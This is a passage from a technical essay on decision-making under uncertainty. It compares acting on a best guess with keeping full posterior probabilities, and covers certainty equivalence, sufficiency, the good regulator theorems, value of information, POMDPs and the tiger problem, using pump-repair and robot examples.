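Peter Whittle's *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986) derives a modified form of certainty equivalence for losses of this kind. Hansen and Sargent describe a related result for planners who distrust their model and want to limit the damage if it is wrong. These planners can still start by solving the problem as if the future were known, as in the usual method, but they then insert forecasts from a deliberately pessimistic version of the model. In the one-period example, the stronger correction is the ordinary plug-in decision for an estimate of 1.33m. A single number is still enough to choose the action, but calculating it requires the variance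 and the degree of aversion, not just the posterior mean.

Hans Witsenhausen found a limit on what the mean can cost when the loss is the distance between the action and the true value, instead of its square. *Certainty equivalence* (2024), a set of lecture notes based on his 1969 paper, proves that the plug-in decision from the mean never has more than three times the expected loss of the Bayes act. Let w be the mean of the unknown W, p the allowed action nearest to w, and a any other allowed action. Going from p to W by way of w and a can't be shorter than going directly, so

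‖p − W‖ ≤ ‖p − w‖ + ‖w − a‖ + ‖a − W‖

Since p is the allowed action nearest to w, the first distance is no greater than the second. The distance from a to the mean of W is at most the average distance from a to W. The average of the right-hand side is therefore at most three times the expected loss of a. If every value is allowed, p equals w, so the first distance is zero and the factor falls to two.

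The notes give an example in which the loss gets close to the limit of three. Suppose the only allowed actions are −1 and 1, and W is −1 with a probability of 0.99 and 99 with a probability of 0.01. The mean is 0, which is equally far from both actions, so someone relying on it might choose 1, with an expected loss of 2.96. Choosing −1, which happens to be the mode, has an expected loss of only 1.

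No such limit applies to the mode. Suppose the value 0 has a probability of 0.02, and 98 different values between 100 and 101 have a probability of 0.01 each. Acting on the mode has an expected loss of about 98.5, more than 40 times the lowest possible. Acting on the mean has an expected loss of about 3.9, less than twice the lowest. The ratio for the mode can be as large as we like if there are more values near 100, each less probable.

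### What large amounts of data change

The choice between the mode, the mean and the median often becomes less important as data accumulate. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes how. Suppose the observations are independent, the model is correct and smooth enough, and the prior density is continuous and positive around the true value. With n observations, the posterior for a parameter θ is then approximately Gaussian, with mean θ̂ and variance

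1 / (n × I(θ))

θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ on average. Four times as much data halves the standard deviation, and the influence of the prior fades.

The two engineers who disagreed about the failure probability of a new pump model had seen one failure in four tests. Their MAP estimates were 0.25 and 0.33, depending on the scale, and the posterior had a standard deviation of 0.18. After 100 failures in 400 tests, their estimates would be 0.250 and 0.251, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The gap shrinks from nearly half a standard deviation to about a twentieth of one. If the loss changes gradually with the failure probability, the earlier bound of 2K × E[d] shrinks too, so almost any sensible point estimate will do.

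A decision with a sharp threshold can still depend on the spread of the posterior. Suppose the right choice is to reject the model if its failure probability is above 0.3 and accept it otherwise, and wrongly accepting it is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. After the 400 tests, there is still about a 1.5% chance that the failure probability is above 0.3. That is enough for the plant to reject the model, though someone with only the estimate of 0.25 would accept it.

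With a finite list of possible values, certainty grows faster because the likelihood ratios multiply. The eB bound then becomes small even for a very large fixed B.

More data about a pump model won't necessarily settle whether a particular pump will fail. Thousands of tests can show that a quarter of such pumps fail, but the next one still has a 25% chance of failing. Sosa and colleagues give the formula for a Gaussian measurement with a variance of 1. If the posterior variance of its mean is τ², the variance of the next measurement is τ² + 1, which never falls below 1. A point estimate of a parameter can therefore be good enough for a decision even when a point prediction of the next outcome isn't.

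In some problems, the posterior narrows without becoming Gaussian. The theorem requires that the range of possible observations doesn't depend on the parameter. Suppose loads on a beam are equally likely to take any value from 0 up to an unknown maximum, and the largest of about 100 observed loads is 100 kg. Sosa and colleagues show that, with a suitable prior, the posterior for the maximum peaks at the largest observed load and decreases above it. The MAP estimate is therefore 100 kg, the lowest value the true maximum could have. The posterior mean is about 101 kg, with a standard deviation of about 1 kg. More data narrow the posterior, but the MAP estimate stays about one standard deviation below the mean.

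The true value can also lie at the edge of what the prior allows, or outside it. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, analyses these two cases separately, after proving that the posterior approaches a Gaussian without the usual smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave. If the prior excludes the true value, the posterior concentrates around the permitted value whose predictions are closest to those of the true value, and the posterior's width shrinks at a different rate.

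A large number of tests may also include few of the events that matter. With a flat prior, 100 tests without a failure give a MAP estimate of 0 for the failure probability and a posterior mean of 1/102. If a failure would cost $10,000, the posterior mean gives an expected cost of about $98 per use, so a $50 safeguard that prevents failure is worth buying even for a single use. The MAP estimate gives an expected cost of $0, so a decision based on it would be not to buy the safeguard.

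Some hypotheses remain uncertain no matter how much evidence of one kind we collect. The vibration recording from the first pump was equally probable whether the cause was a leaking seal or a stuck valve, so more recordings like it would leave the odds between those causes at 5 to 2. Only a different kind of evidence could help tell them apart.

*Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) notes that when the unknown is an entire function, a posterior can converge to the truth even though its credible sets contain the truth more or less often than their stated probability.

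A wrong model can have the same effect even with a single parameter. *Variational bagging* (2025) describes a result by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart, who proved that the posterior can still become Gaussian but generally has the wrong spread. For example, an engineer might assume that a gauge has a standard error of 1 when it is 2. After 100 readings, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, although the estimate's actual standard error is 0.2. The estimate of the mean is sound, but any decision that uses the spread will use a value half the correct size.

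If a finite list of hypotheses doesn't include the truth, the posterior usually settles on the one closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth does. That hypothesis may not be the best one for the decision. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a problem with infinitely many candidate classifiers in which the MAP choice makes more errors than the best available classifier, by a fixed margin that remains however much data is collected. Averaging over the full posterior fails in the same way, so keeping all the probabilities doesn't fix a model that is wrong in this respect.

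## What must be kept when later decisions are unknown?

To choose a repair, the mechanic needed to know only whether the bearing's probability was below about 0.15. If the log had no other use, the technician could have recorded a yes or a no. But technicians usually fill in a log before anyone knows which decisions it will be used for, and a warranty claim or a different repair may depend on another feature of the posterior.

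### A bet on the best guess

Suppose the evidence leaves a hypothesis H with a probability of 0.6 in half of all cases and 0.9 in the other half. H is the most probable hypothesis every time, so a log of best guesses has the entry "H" for all of them. Someone then offers a bet on each case that pays 1 if H is true and costs 4 if it is false. If H has probability p, the expected gain is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

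which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

A person with the full posteriors takes the bet when the probability of H is 0.9, for an expected gain of 0.5, and declines it when the probability is 0.6. Their expected gain averages 0.25 per case. A person with only the label can know at best that H is true in 75% of the cases marked "H". At 0.75 the bet loses 0.25 on average, so this person always declines and gains nothing. Someone who treats "H" as certain takes every bet and loses an average of 0.25 per case.

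The result depends on the stakes. The table gives the average gain per case when a winning bet still pays 1 but the amount lost on a losing bet changes.

| Cost if H is false | Full posterior | "H", read as right 75% of the time | "H", read as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |

If the cost is 1.5 or less, the bet is worth taking at both 0.6 and 0.9, and if the cost is 9 or more, the bet is worth taking at neither. In both cases the label, read correctly, is as good as the posterior. Between those limits, the bet is worth taking at 0.9 but not at 0.6, so the label isn't enough to decide.

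### Summaries that lose nothing

Some summaries can safely replace the full data whatever the later decision. Suppose an engineer tests three pumps of a new model and one fails. If the failure probability is p, each of the three possible orders of results has probability p(1 − p)². Given exactly one failure, each order therefore has probability 1/3, whatever p is. The number of failures is a sufficient statistic for p, so the engineer can forget the order.

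Someone who has only the count can generate a substitute for the original data by picking one of the three orders at random. The substitute has the same distribution as the real sequence for every value of p, so any decision rule works equally well on either.

With a finite list of hypotheses, a record can merge two datasets if the probability of one is the same multiple of the other's under every hypothesis. That common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posteriors are the same. For example, a slow fall in pressure had likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 for the seal, bearing and valve. A reading with likelihoods of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2 would lead to the same posterior, so the log need not record which one occurred. If no hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, the posterior merges exactly the datasets with proportional likelihoods, so it is a sufficient statistic and no coarser record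 is sufficient.

In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell approached this subject by comparing sources of evidence. In his theory, an experiment is a table that gives the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Experiment B is a garbling of experiment A if someone could produce B's results by randomly altering A's, without knowing which hypothesis is true. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) gives a short proof of the central result, the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem. A allows an expected loss at least as low as B's, for every prior and loss function, if and only if B is a garbling of A.

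Half of the proof is easy. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A's result can scramble it into a result from B and then follow the best rule for B, so A can't be worse. This assumes that people make the best use of what they have, since extra data can harm someone who follows a fixed rule. The harder half is showing that if B is not a garbling of A, B is better for some decision.

An exercise in Liang's lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows why the theorem has to cover every decision. Two states are equally probable, and an instrument identifies the right one 75% of the time. A second independent reading doesn't help someone who only has to guess the state. If the readings agree, the guess stays the same, and if they disagree, the two states are equally probable again. The chance of guessing right is 75% with one reading or two.

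The second reading is valuable for the bet that gains 1 if right and loses 4 if wrong. One reading never raises a state's probability above 0.75, so nobody should bet after only one. Two readings agree 5/8 of the time, and the state they indicate then has probability 0.9. Betting on that state only when the readings agree gains about 0.31 on average over all cases, including those with no bet.

In many pairs of experiments, neither is better for every decision. One inspection might show only whether the seal is leaking, and another only whether the bearing is worn. Neither is a garbling of the other, and which is better depends on the repair under consideration. A label is easier to compare with the data behind it, because the label is always a garbling of the data. It therefore can't be more useful than the data, and the only open question is whether it is ever less useful.

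### When does a summary serve every later decision?

The Bayes risk of a decision problem is the lowest expected loss achievable with the available information. For finite problems, Rianne de Heide (2026) proves in *Statistical reduction before the target is known* that a statistic allows the same Bayes risk as the full data in every later decision problem with finitely many actions if and only if the statistic is sufficient. The result is a finite version of classical work by Blackwell and Bahadur, with a direct proof.

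If a statistic T is sufficient, someone who has only T can achieve the same expected loss as someone with the real data. They draw a dataset at random from those consistent with T, then apply the best rule for full data to it.

Now suppose T is not sufficient. Then no random procedure that starts from T can reproduce the distribution of the data under every hypothesis at once. Write the true distributions as a table with one entry, P(x | θ), for each dataset x and hypothesis θ. The tables that someone can produce from T form a closed convex set, and the true table lies outside it. A standard theorem of geometry then provides weights h(θ, x) for which the sum

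Σ h(θ, x) P(x | θ)

is larger for the true table than for any table that someone can produce from T.

The weights define a decision at which T falls short. The available actions are to name one of the possible datasets, and naming dataset a when θ is true has the loss

L(θ, a) = c − h(θ, a) / π(θ)

where π(θ) is the prior probability of θ and c is large enough to keep every loss from being negative. A person with the data can name the dataset they saw, which gives an expected loss of c minus the sum above. Any rule based on T alone has a smaller sum and so a larger expected loss. Proving this for one prior is enough, because changing the prior has the same effect as rescaling the losses for each hypothesis.

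Merging two datasets with different posteriors into one record also causes losses on ordinary bets, which are more likely to arise than a decision about which dataset to name. At least one hypothesis is more probable after one dataset than after the other. A bet on that hypothesis with a break-even probability between the two is worth taking in the first case but not in the second. Someone with only the merged record has to treat both cases alike, so they will either pass up the good bet or accept the bad one.

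A MAP label is therefore enough for every decision only if all the data that lead to that label give the same posterior. This is true of a gauge with only two readings, where one leads to "seal" and the other to "bearing". The label then identifies the reading, so a reader who knows the gauge can work out the posterior. If both readings lead to "seal" but one supports it more strongly, the reader can't recover the posterior from the label.

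De Heide also concludes that if no two possible datasets have proportional likelihoods, each has its own posterior, so a record that serves all decisions must distinguish every dataset from every other. Replacing the raw data with the posterior then merges no datasets, which is discouraging for compression.

Sufficiency also depends on the list of hypotheses. Two pressure readings might be equally probable under each of the seal, bearing and valve hypotheses, so the log records the same posterior for either one. If an engineer later adds a cracked casing to the list, one reading might be eight times as probable as the other under that hypothesis. The stored posterior can't show which reading the technician saw, so the engineer will need the original data.

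Not knowing the later question can also increase the amount of evidence needed. De Heide considers m parts, each in one of two conditions, with separate noisy readings for each part. A technician chooses which part to test next and when to stop, and someone names the part they want to know about only after testing ends. If the answer must meet the same error limit whichever part is named, the lowest average number of readings is exactly m times the number for one part. For example, suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the part's condition. With an error limit of 5%, de Heide's bound is at least 5.3 readings per part on average, or 53 for ten parts.

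The factor of m applies because a reading of one part gives no information about the others. The factor can be smaller when one reading gives information about several parts. The guarantee fails if someone chooses which part to ask about after seeing the readings, for example by picking the one that looks worst.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A reasoner who drops the posterior will do worse at some decisions, but this doesn't show that a reasoner who does well at the decisions they actually face must have kept it.

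In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. In their setup, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome and doesn't randomise unnecessarily. Conant and Ashby proved that such a regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. If it sometimes steered a state to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always steering that state to whichever outcome was more common overall.

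The Good Regulator Theorem proves much less than it claims, as John Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that just copies the state would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, which leaves no uncertainty to track. A commenter on Wentworth's post added that low entropy need not be good, since a regulator that keeps the streets full of rubbish also makes the outcome very predictable.

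Wentworth first changed the goal from low entropy to high expected utility and let the regulator see only some evidence about the state. The regulator faces the same problem after any two pieces of evidence that give the same posterior, so if it has no needless variation, its response depends on the evidence only through the posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the same result for a regulator that minimises entropy, a case Wentworth had left open. The proof uses the fact that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so randomising between responses can't help.

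Neither result shows that a regulator calculates a posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that such theorems concern how a regulator's responses depend on its inputs, not how it produces them. A table listing the best response to each piece of evidence would satisfy them without containing any probabilities. A commenter on that post objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything and falls outside the theorem. The author replied that the setup was a toy model, not a guide to building thermostats.

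*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases by changing what counts as a model. Suppose an agent and its environment, started in suitable states, stay within some acceptable set of states forever. The paper proves that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates as inputs arrive. These beliefs are about what is possible and contain no probabilities. They can also be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choices. Because the theorem is broad enough to cover a thermostat, it can't show that good regulation requires a posterior.

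### A memory that must serve many games

Wentworth's main repair gives the regulator a memory, M. The regulator sees evidence X about the state S and stores information about it in M. Later it learns Y, which determines the game it has to play, and chooses a response using only M and Y. In the proof, Y is independent of S, so it sets the task without adding evidence about S.

Wentworth's four conditions are that the regulator makes optimal decisions, its information arrives in more than one stage, storing information uses resources, and the later information can determine which of many games is played. The last condition means that whenever two pieces of evidence give different posteriors, the best responses differ in at least one game.

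Under these conditions, M takes the same value for two pieces of evidence if and only if they give the same posterior. The argument is short if each game has a unique best response. If the two posteriors differ, the best responses differ in some game, and the regulator can make both only if M differs too. If the posteriors are the same, the best response is the same in every game, so storing different values of M would waste memory.

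In the bet example, the cost of losing determines which game is played. If the cost could be 1, 4 or 9, the memory would have to distinguish a posterior of 0.6 from one of 0.9, because they lead to different decisions when the cost is 4. If the cost were always 1, a regulator that minimised memory would merge them. One game is enough to separate two posteriors, but separating more posteriors requires more games. If the probability of H could be any value from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, separating all nine values with bets of this kind would require eight different break-even points, one between each pair of neighbouring values.

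M has to sort the evidence into the same groups as the posterior does, but it can name those groups in any way. Wentworth's conclusion that M must store "exactly the posterior" is true only in this sense. M could store "A" for a posterior of 0.6 and "B" for 0.9, as long as the rest of the regulator could use those labels to choose the right action in each game. MAP labels would also be enough where each one corresponds to a single posterior.

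*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* criticises the whole line of work as an obvious consequence of known facts about minimal sufficient statistics. It adds that a regulator with a fixed goal only needs to predict how well each course of action will serve it. Someone who can estimate the value of every move in a board game can play well without predicting the board. In a comment, Wentworth accepted the criticism for Conant and Ashby's theorem and "at least somewhat" for the repaired one. The criticism seems fair as a point about the mathematics, since the repaired result follows mostly from the many-games condition. The repair is still useful because it identifies variety in the later games as the feature of a task that makes a posterior necessary.

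### Testing a memory with bets

Wentworth's theorem requires perfect decisions and a memory with no spare capacity. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi (2026) asks what follows when an agent only does well on average and may choose at random. The agent gets partial observations of a hidden state. Control engineers call the posterior over that state the belief state, and they have long known that an optimal controller can base its actions on it alone. That result doesn't show that a controller needs the belief state.

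Nayebi reduces the problem to bets at even odds. A test specifies a series of actions and an event that may follow, such as an alarm within the next hour. The agent bets that the event will happen or that it won't, and wins if it is right. Let p be the probability of the event given everything observed so far, m the distance between p and ½, and w the probability that the agent chooses the worse bet. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so the agent's chance of winning is 2mw below the best possible. Nayebi expresses this shortfall as a share of the best possible chance and calls it the normalised regret:

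δ = 4mw / (1 + 2m)

If p is 0.9 and the agent chooses the worse bet a quarter of the time, it wins 70% of the time instead of 90%, a regret of about 0.22. If p is close to ½, even bad choices barely lower its win rate, so low regret is weak evidence of how the agent bets on such events.

Suppose two pumps have the same current pressure but different histories, and the probability of an alarm within the hour is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. An agent whose memory is the same for both must bet the same way on both, or with the same probabilities if it randomises. Its chances of choosing the worse bet for each pump always add up to 1, so its average regret over the pair is at least 0.44.

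More generally, suppose an examiner repeatedly draws two histories with the same latest observation, together with a test. Let s be the share of draws in which the agent's memory merges the histories although p is at least ½ + γ for one and at most ½ − γ for the other. Nayebi proves that the average regret is at least

s × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ at 0.4, an agent that merged such histories in 10% of draws would have an average regret of at least 0.044, so an agent with lower regret must merge them less often. Earlier work by Jonathan Richens and colleagues recovered a model of the environment from an agent's choices, but it assumed that the agent could see the whole state and performed well on every task, whereas Nayebi's bound holds without either assumption.

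But the theorem doesn't apply to posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9, because both are on the same side of ½. Nayebi proves with a counterexample that this limit comes from the even-odds bets, not from the proof. The counterexample has four hidden states, only two of which are possible at the start, and the more probable one can have any probability between ½ and 1. The best bet on every test is the same throughout that range, so perfect betting doesn't reveal the probability, and an agent that stored only the more probable state would have no regret.

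With three or more hypotheses, a MAP label may not be enough to decide whether to take a bet, even one at 1:1 odds. The posteriors (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both produce the label "seal", but a 1:1 bet that the seal is at fault is worth taking only under the second.

Nayebi recovers the probabilities by changing the stakes. The agent now chooses between winning if the event happens and playing a lottery with a known chance of winning. Preferring the event to a lottery with a chance of 0.8 is the same choice as taking the earlier bet that pays 1 and costs 4. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the estimate of p is the average probability with which the agent prefers the event. The estimate's mean squared error is at most

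2δ̄ + 1 / (4K²)

where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15. With only one lottery, at a chance of ½, the limit is 0.5, which is no help in estimating a probability.

These results show that an agent that bets well at many stakes must behave as though it has the probabilities, and its memory must support that behaviour. As with Wentworth's theorem, the memory could represent the probabilities in any form.

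### When a coarser record is enough

The theorems require a record to preserve a distinction only if later tasks depend on it. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish cases that its tasks never test. If "yes" is nearly always the right answer in an evaluation, an agent that always says "yes" and remembers nothing can still score well.

De Heide likewise notes that coarser records may be enough when people know something about the losses. If every later bet on H will either win 1 or lose 4, the log only has to record whether the probability of H is above 0.8. If the only later task is to name the most probable cause, the MAP label is enough. A plant that only had to answer that question could keep just the labels for years without complaints, but that wouldn't show that the labels could support a different decision.

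A record can also be good enough without being perfect. In 1964, the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure called deficiency, based on how well someone with the record can make up data that resemble the real data. For each hypothesis, compare the distributions of the made-up and the real data, and find the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The deficiency, ε, is the average of these differences, weighted by the prior, for the best way of making up the data. Van Rooyen's version of Le Cam's theorem implies that, for any decision with losses between 0 and B, the record adds at most

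εB

to the lowest expected loss. No smaller ε would work for every such decision.

In the bet example, H is true in 75% of cases. The evidence that leaves H at 0.6 turns up in 40% of the cases where H is true and 80% of the cases where it is false. The label is "H" either way, so someone who has only the label must simulate that evidence at a single rate. The best rate is 40%, which is right when H is true and off by 0.4 when H is false. H is false in 25% of cases, so the deficiency is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

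The bound uses losses measured relative to the best choice in hindsight. For the bet that costs 3, declining when H is true has a loss of 1, and accepting when H is false has a loss of 3. The bound is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which equals the value given up in the table by keeping only the label. For the bet that costs 4, the bound is 0.4, and keeping only the label gave up 0.25.

If the two posteriors were 0.98 and 0.99 instead of 0.6 and 0.9, the deficiency would be only about 0.0025. Keeping only the label would then add at most 0.25 to the expected loss of any decision with losses up to 100. But the bound assumes that the reader knows how often the label is right and chooses accordingly. With posteriors of 0.6 and 0.9 and a bet that loses 4 if H is false, someone who treated "H" as certain would do worse than someone with the full posterior by an average of 0.5 per case, which is more than the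 bound of 0.4.

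## Can someone who acts on the best guess tell when to look further?

A mechanic who is about to repair the first pump could inspect the bearing first, which would show for certain whether it is worn. Whether the inspection is worth its price depends on how likely it is to change the repair and how much the change would save. The value of information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of choosing the best action after seeing the result:

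minₐ E[L(a, θ)] − E[ minₐ E[L(a, θ) | y] ]

Here L is the loss, a is the action, θ is the true fault and y is the result.

With the repair costs given earlier, in hundreds of dollars, the best action now is to replace the bearing, at an expected cost of 19.5. After an inspection, the mechanic would replace the bearing if it was worn and the seal if it wasn't. The expected cost would be

0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 11

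so the inspection is worth 8.5, or $850. Finding out the exact fault would be worth no more, because replacing the seal is the cheapest action for a stuck valve as well as for a leaking seal. Inspecting the valve is worth only $100. There is a 0.2 chance of finding it stuck, and in that case the mechanic would save $500 by replacing the seal instead of the bearing.

An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change the repair. This mechanic treats "seal" as certain, so no result would change what they do. They expect to pay $500 with or without an inspection, and wouldn't pay anything for one. But they have more to gain from it than anyone. Replacing the seal has a true expected cost of $3,650, and they would save $2,550 on average by inspecting the bearing and replacing it if it was worn.

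For the second pump, where the bearing has a probability of only 0.01, the same inspection is worth $85. At a price of $200, it is worth buying only for the first pump, but the log entry for both is "seal". Someone who assumes that entry is right 74% of the time would inspect both pumps.

### Decisions about a hidden state that changes

The pump's fault stays the same while the mechanic investigates. A robot finding its way around an office building has a harder problem, because it moves as it gathers evidence, and its wheels and sensors are unreliable. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) models such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the world is in one of several states, which the agent can't see directly. Each action brings a reward that depends on the state, may change the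 state, and produces an observation that gives some evidence about the new one.

The agent's belief state, b, gives the current probability b(s) of each state s. If the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of then observing o. The belief update is Bayes' rule with an extra step to account for movement.

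In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise takes it west. If a wall is in the way, it stays where it is. If it doesn't see the goal after the first attempt, its probabilities for the four squares become (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After another attempt with the same result, they are (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The robot has probably been pushing against the east wall, and should turn round.

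The belief state is enough to choose the best action because future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the current state, and the belief state contains all the information from the past about that state. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore give the same probabilities of future rewards and observations under any plan.

Kaelbling and colleagues also consider storing only the most probable state. They reject this as a general method because the best action can depend on how unsure the agent is. A lost robot may do better to read a sign than to head for where the goal probably is. The model treats reading a sign like any other action, since every action can affect both the world and what the agent knows. For example, asking for directions also delays the robot, and driving into a dead end also shows it where it is.

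A fixed plan's expected reward is the average of its rewards in the different states, weighted by their probabilities. With two states, its graph against the probability of one of them is a straight line. The best achievable expected reward follows the highest line at each point, so its graph is convex, like the inside of a bowl. An observation may change the belief state, but the average of the possible new belief states, weighted by their probabilities, equals the old one. Because the graph is convex, the best expected reward after the observation is, on average, at least as high as before. Free information therefore can't lower the expected reward of an agent that chooses the best plan for its belief state.

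### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the choice between acting and looking with two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, a new round begins with the tiger placed at random.

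One report from the left and one from the right cancel out, so the belief state depends only on the number of reports from the left minus the number from the right.

| Lead of one side, in reports | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

A controller that acts on the most likely state chooses the action that would be best if that state were certain. If the tiger were certainly on the left, the best action would be to open the right door, and listening would only reduce the reward by 1. The same goes for the other side, so this controller never listens. At even odds it opens a door, for an average reward of −45. Even if it were given one report without the penalty for listening, it would then open a door immediately, for an average of −6.5.

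In the repeated game, when later rewards count for less, the best policy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead. This takes about 2.7 reports on average and leads to the right door 97% of the time, for an average gain of about 4 per round. Someone who faced the doors only once and was in no hurry would do best to wait for a lead of three, which would raise the average gain to about 5.2. The smaller lead is better in the repeated game because extra listening delays the next prize.

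An agent can follow this policy without calculating any probabilities, just by keeping count of the lead. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this count is the least memory that allows optimal play. Remembering only the most probable state isn't enough, because that state is the same for a lead of one, when the agent should listen again, as for a lead of two, when it should open a door. If what the agent hears is right only 65% of the time, the best policy is to wait for a lead of five.

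### Robots that act on the most likely state

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable in general, so engineers often use simpler rules. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien (1996), in *Acting Uncertainty*, compared several of them in simulation and on a real robot. One of the simplest, the most-likely-state rule, works out the best action for each state as if the robot could see it, then takes the action for the currently most probable state. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) still covers the rule.

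Brooks (2007), in *Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, considers this rule a good approximation when the probability is tightly concentrated and the most likely state is never far from the true one. A robot that knows its position to within a few centimetres will usually need the same turn wherever in that range it is. The rule is riskier in a case Kaelbling and colleagues describe, where a robot is almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. The right route may be completely different on the two floors, and a glance at a sign would tell the robot which floor it is on. Averaging the two positions wouldn't help either, since the result would be between the fifth and sixth floors.

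The Q-MDP rule scores each action in each state as if the agent will see the true state from the next step onwards. It then averages each action's scores, weighted by the probabilities of all the states, and picks the action with the highest average. In the tiger problem, this rule makes the best choices. Opening a door has an immediate expected reward of 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the prize is behind it, and listening has a reward of −1. Under the rule's assumption, the agent will know where the tiger is at the next step whichever action it takes, so only these immediate rewards affect the choice. The rule therefore opens the door only when p is above 0.9, which takes a lead of two.

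Q-MDP chooses to listen because listening carries only a small penalty, not because it is informative. Suppose the agent can also wait, which has a reward of 0 and provides no evidence. At even odds, Q-MDP ranks waiting (0) above listening (−1). Waiting leaves the agent's belief state unchanged, so it waits forever. Brooks warns that Q-MDP can repeat an action endlessly when the action looks reasonable in most states but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

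Under other rules, the agent sometimes acts to gather information. Brooks describes one called action entropy, which uses the probability that each action is best. If these probabilities are spread across several actions, the agent takes whichever action will most reduce its uncertainty in one step. Otherwise, it follows a simpler rule such as Q-MDP. Doubts that don't affect the decision therefore don't lead the agent to look further. For the pump, uncertainty between a leaking seal and a stuck valve wouldn't trigger an inspection, because replacing the seal is the best action for both.

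The weakness of action entropy is that somebody has to choose the threshold. In the tiger problem, the entropy is 0.61 bits at a lead of one and 0.20 bits at a lead of two, so a threshold of 0.4 bits gives the best policy. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were only 10, one report would be enough, since opening a door after it would gain 7 on average. But the entropy would still be 0.61 bits, which is above the threshold, so the agent would keep listening. Brooks makes the general point that uncertainty matters only when it interferes with the agent's aims, and that no fixed setting can capture this. Another rule, coastal navigation, adds a penalty for passing through places where the sensors reveal little, and somebody has to choose the size of that penalty too.

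Brooks tested planning with the whole distribution on a real robot and found it significantly more robust than planning with only the most likely states and outcomes. The simpler planner left out uncertainty about how the robot would move as well as about where it was, so the test doesn't show how much of the difference came from storing a single position.

Probabilities can also help when a computer searches for a plan in advance. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) compares new methods of guiding such a search with Q-MDP and with a method that focuses on the most likely state. The new methods take longer to compute at each step but significantly reduce the total running time. They help most on tasks that require a demanding series of actions to gather information.

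### Steering and learning at the same time

Control engineers use the term "dual control" for policies that experiment on a system while steering it. Suppose a tank is 10 degrees too hot and the operator has a dial with no markings. Turning the dial by u is equally likely to raise or lower the temperature by u degrees. The temperature also drifts randomly by about 1 degree per period, and the loss in each period is the square of the distance from the right temperature.

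The dial's average effect is zero, so an operator who replaces the unknown effect with its average will conclude that the dial does nothing and leave it alone. That is the best choice for a single period. But the tank stays about 10 degrees too hot, at a loss of about 100 per period, and the operator learns nothing about the dial.

Another operator turns the dial by 3. The temperature error becomes about 7 or 13 degrees, so the average loss in that period is 109. The drift is small enough that the operator now almost certainly knows which way the dial works and can remove nearly all of the error in the next period. The experiment adds 9 to the loss in one period and reduces it by about 100 in every later one.

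Someone who acts on a single best guess might pick "clockwise is cooler" and turn the dial by the full 10. The error would end up near 0 or near 20, for an average loss of 200. This also shows which way the dial works, but with a much larger loss than a deliberate test. An operator who treated the guess as certain would have to attribute a rise of 10 degrees to random drift.

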